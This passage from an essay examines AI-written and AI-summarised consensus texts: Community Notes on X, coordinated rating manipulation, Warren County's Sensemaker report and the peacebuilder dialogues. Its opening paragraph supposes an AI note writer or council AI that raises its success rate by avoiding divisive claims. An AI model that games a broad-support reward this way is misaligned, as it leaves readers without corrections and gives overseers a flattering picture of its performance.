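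The first step shows that a system rewarded for broad support can succeed without better wording, by avoiding posts on which support is hard to get. In the largest pool of flagged posts, the classifier kept 17% of the posts and discarded about a quarter of those on which a person had written a helpful note. Some of these were probably low-visibility posts that would have attracted few ratings. But if X's writer also learned to skip the most divisive claims, its success rate would rise and readers would be worse off. A council's AI could do the same by summarising residents' views on benches but not on the road closure.

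### Notes that nobody sees

Most notes never reach the public. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaming Consensus* that, in data up to January 2025, 7.9% of 1.85 million notes were rated helpful, 4.0% were rated unhelpful and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. DiResta found that the share still waiting was again 88% in October 2026. Adding AI writers has increased the number of notes rated helpful, but has not made a proposed note much more likely to be resolved.

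The status "Needs more ratings" applies both to notes that few volunteers have rated and to notes that have enough ratings but not enough agreement. In June 2026, 54% of the notes with this status had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum a note needs to succeed. Treating all the unseen notes as failures of consensus therefore exaggerates how divided the raters are.

Truong and colleagues cite one study in which 74% of misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it. They also report that notes that did appear took an average of 26 hours, by which time most people who will see a post have seen it. R Street Institute reports that AI and human notes both take a median of about six hours to reach a verdict. The two delay figures cover different periods, and a few very slow notes can raise an average far above the median.

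Notes seem to work once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% after a note was attached, and another study in which 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate. This gives some support to Stray's argument that two opposed sides will check each other's facts. But the programme also requires sources, so cross-camp approval may not be the only reason the notes are accurate.

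The drawback is that either camp can in effect block a correction. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours and runs an AI note writer, gives an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Influential accounts on X alleged that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed this, and both people and AI systems wrote notes, but none passed. DiResta still supports the programme because a correction that does pass may reach people who distrust professional fact-checkers. But she finds that even well-supported corrections often fail to appear on intensely partisan subjects.

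Such a veto would be worse for a summary of a dispute than for a note. A post without a note looks like any other post, but a council that couldn't get both sides to approve an account of the Harbour Street dispute would have nothing to publish. It would need a fallback, such as publishing the best-scoring draft with each side's level of approval beside it.

### Raters who suppress or promote notes

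On X, the incentive to misreport ratings already exists in practice. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that contradicted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and was rated helpful about three hours after it was proposed. The account behind the claim then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, although later honest ratings could have had the same effect. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and another one.

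Outsiders can't tell which real ratings are honest, so Truong and colleagues ran the published Community Notes program on simulated ratings, where they knew how helpful each note was. In the main tests, 10,750 simulated raters judged 20,000 notes. Even when every rater was honest, the program typically left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. The main problem may be too few ratings, since the program missed only about 1% of helpful notes in a smaller test where every rater judged every note.

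The researchers then made some raters mark down helpful notes from one camp. Between 5% and about 20% of raters were enough to suppress nearly all of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the other raters were and which notes they chose to rate. Notes from the other camp were hardly affected. Readers would see a one-sided selection of published notes and might conclude that one camp posted most of the falsehoods. When dishonest raters marked down helpful notes from both camps, the system broke down once they made up about 12% of raters.

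These percentages depend on assumptions about how people rate, and real groups may behave less consistently. Manipulating ratings with a fifth of all raters on X would also require a very large number of people to coordinate. But most notes get few ratings, so a much smaller group could make up a large share of the people who rate a particular note.

Manipulation can also get a bad note over the threshold. Using real notes and ratings, Selvam and colleagues estimated that adding fewer than ten coordinated ratings would have been enough for up to 10.7% of notes of below-median quality. Bridging is harder to cheat than a simple vote, because support from one camp counts for little, but this result shows that a few ratings can create false agreement between the camps on some notes.

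That estimate covers only the central formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and holds some notes back until more ratings arrive, and the team, which includes X employees, says the company has deployed countermeasures. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) argue in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the formula has another weakness, because it gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. They propose a version that also accounts for the quality of raters. It should need fewer ratings and resist manipulation better, but someone has to define a good rater. Defining one by agreement with past results could penalise people with unusual but sincere opinions.

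A town council has an advantage over X because it can invite a random sample of residents to rate a summary, whereas X's volunteers choose which notes to rate. But a council will have hundreds of ratings at best, which makes it harder to detect suspicious groups of raters than it is for X, which compares millions of ratings.

### Bowling Green's plan for 2050

Governments have also used AI to summarise what the public thinks. One of the largest examples comes from Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, the county asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time there what they wanted to see in the community over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part, according to Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*. They posted 3,940 ideas and voted on them more than a million times.

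The voting took place on Polis, an open-source platform where people submit short statements and vote on other people's. They don't reply to one another, so an argument can't take over the discussion. On average, each person voted on about 125 ideas, roughly 3% of the total, and each idea received about 250 votes.

Sensemaker, a tool that Google's Jigsaw unit built on Gemini models, then sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and wrote a public report. According to Apolitical, the tool also highlighted prominent ideas and measured how much agreement or disagreement each attracted. The written summaries are quite general. The paragraph on healthcare, for instance, lists subjects such as access to specialists, better facilities, prevention, addiction and affordability, but a reader could not learn from it who opposed what, or why.

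The residents voted on each other's ideas, but there is no sign that anyone asked them to endorse the AI's report. The closest thing to an endorsement is in *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*, where Google Cloud, which sells the technology, says that 83% of residents surveyed believed the report would lead to a better plan. Residents could believe this without reading the report or finding that it fairly included their views.

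County leaders were pleased by how much people agreed. The county's head, Doug Gorman, told the Bowling Green Daily News that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive. Such figures come from counting votes, which doesn't require a language model. The ideas also had no price attached, and support might fall if residents had to choose between the riverfront and a new school.

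The consultation did lead to further work. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes groups of community leaders who identify shared priorities and recommend projects, and planners have analysed the votes for use in the area's comprehensive plan. Researchers have reused the ideas as test data, including for PROSE's slates of statements. WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project* reports that Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, also started a national version called We the People.

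In Bowling Green anyone could join, so residents with spare time or strong opinions were probably overrepresented. The national project, We the People, instead had around 2,500 participants, with five people chosen at random from every congressional district. The pollster Scott Rasmussen told PBS that the organisers also made the sample representative by party, age, race, gender and education. If the organisers asked participants to react to a summary, they could report each party's reaction separately.

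### Dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The peacebuilder dialogues of 2024 were far smaller, but participants did vote on what the AI wrote. More than 100 people took part between April and July, through a network called the Alliance for Middle East Peace. One group consisted of Jewish Israelis, another of Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and a third of Palestinians from Gaza or the West Bank. They first held separate dialogues, then a joint one.

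Participants answered questions in writing, in their own languages, and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on everything, so software predicted the missing votes. The organisers then looked for answers with support in every group. They first used maximin, which scores each answer by its support in the least satisfied group. When there are many subgroups, by age or religion for example, a single wrong prediction can give a good answer a low score, so the organisers also added answers that scored well under the Community Notes formula.

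GPT-4 models extracted the separate ideas from the selected answers and wrote a clear statement of each. The models' instructions were to preserve participants' own words, because in this conflict a choice of word can imply support for one side. Human experts reviewed the statements, and the participants then voted on them. The final set had five statements to world leaders and five to the people of the region. At least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with each statement.

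This is much better evidence of endorsement than anything from Bowling Green, because people on every side judged the finished text and the organisers reported the lowest figure. Equal weighting was also meant to give each side the same influence despite the unequal numbers the organisers expected. But these were consensus statements, made from answers the organisers had already selected for broad support. Nobody asked the participants to approve a description of what still divided them, which would have been a harder test.

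Even the paper about the project, *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, shows how hard such a description would be to write. It deliberately uses neutral language and omits terms such as "occupation" from its own account of the situation, while acknowledging that the word has a recognised legal meaning and is central to many participants' lives. Some Palestinian readers could reasonably see the omission as taking a side, and some Israeli readers could object in the same way if the word were included.

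Nobody seems to have traced any effect of the statements on the leaders they addressed. The organisers call the project a case study and say they had few opportunities for controlled tests.

### What a comparison group would add

We can't tell from either project what the AI contributed. The peacebuilders might have reached 84% agreement on statements written by an experienced mediator, or on the best of their own answers, unedited. In Bowling Green, a few staff members could have read the 3,940 short ideas in a week or two and written a report that residents liked just as much. Google Cloud says the tool saved an average of 28 days of work, which is a good reason to use it but not evidence that the report was fairer.

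The county could run a useful test quite cheaply, although a comparison group drawn from the same volunteers would not bring in the residents who stayed away. It could pick a few ideas on which the votes were closely divided and have Sensemaker and a staff member each write an account of every dispute from the same votes and comments. It would then show each account to a random half of a new sample of residents, without naming the author, and ask people on each side whether it fairly included their view.
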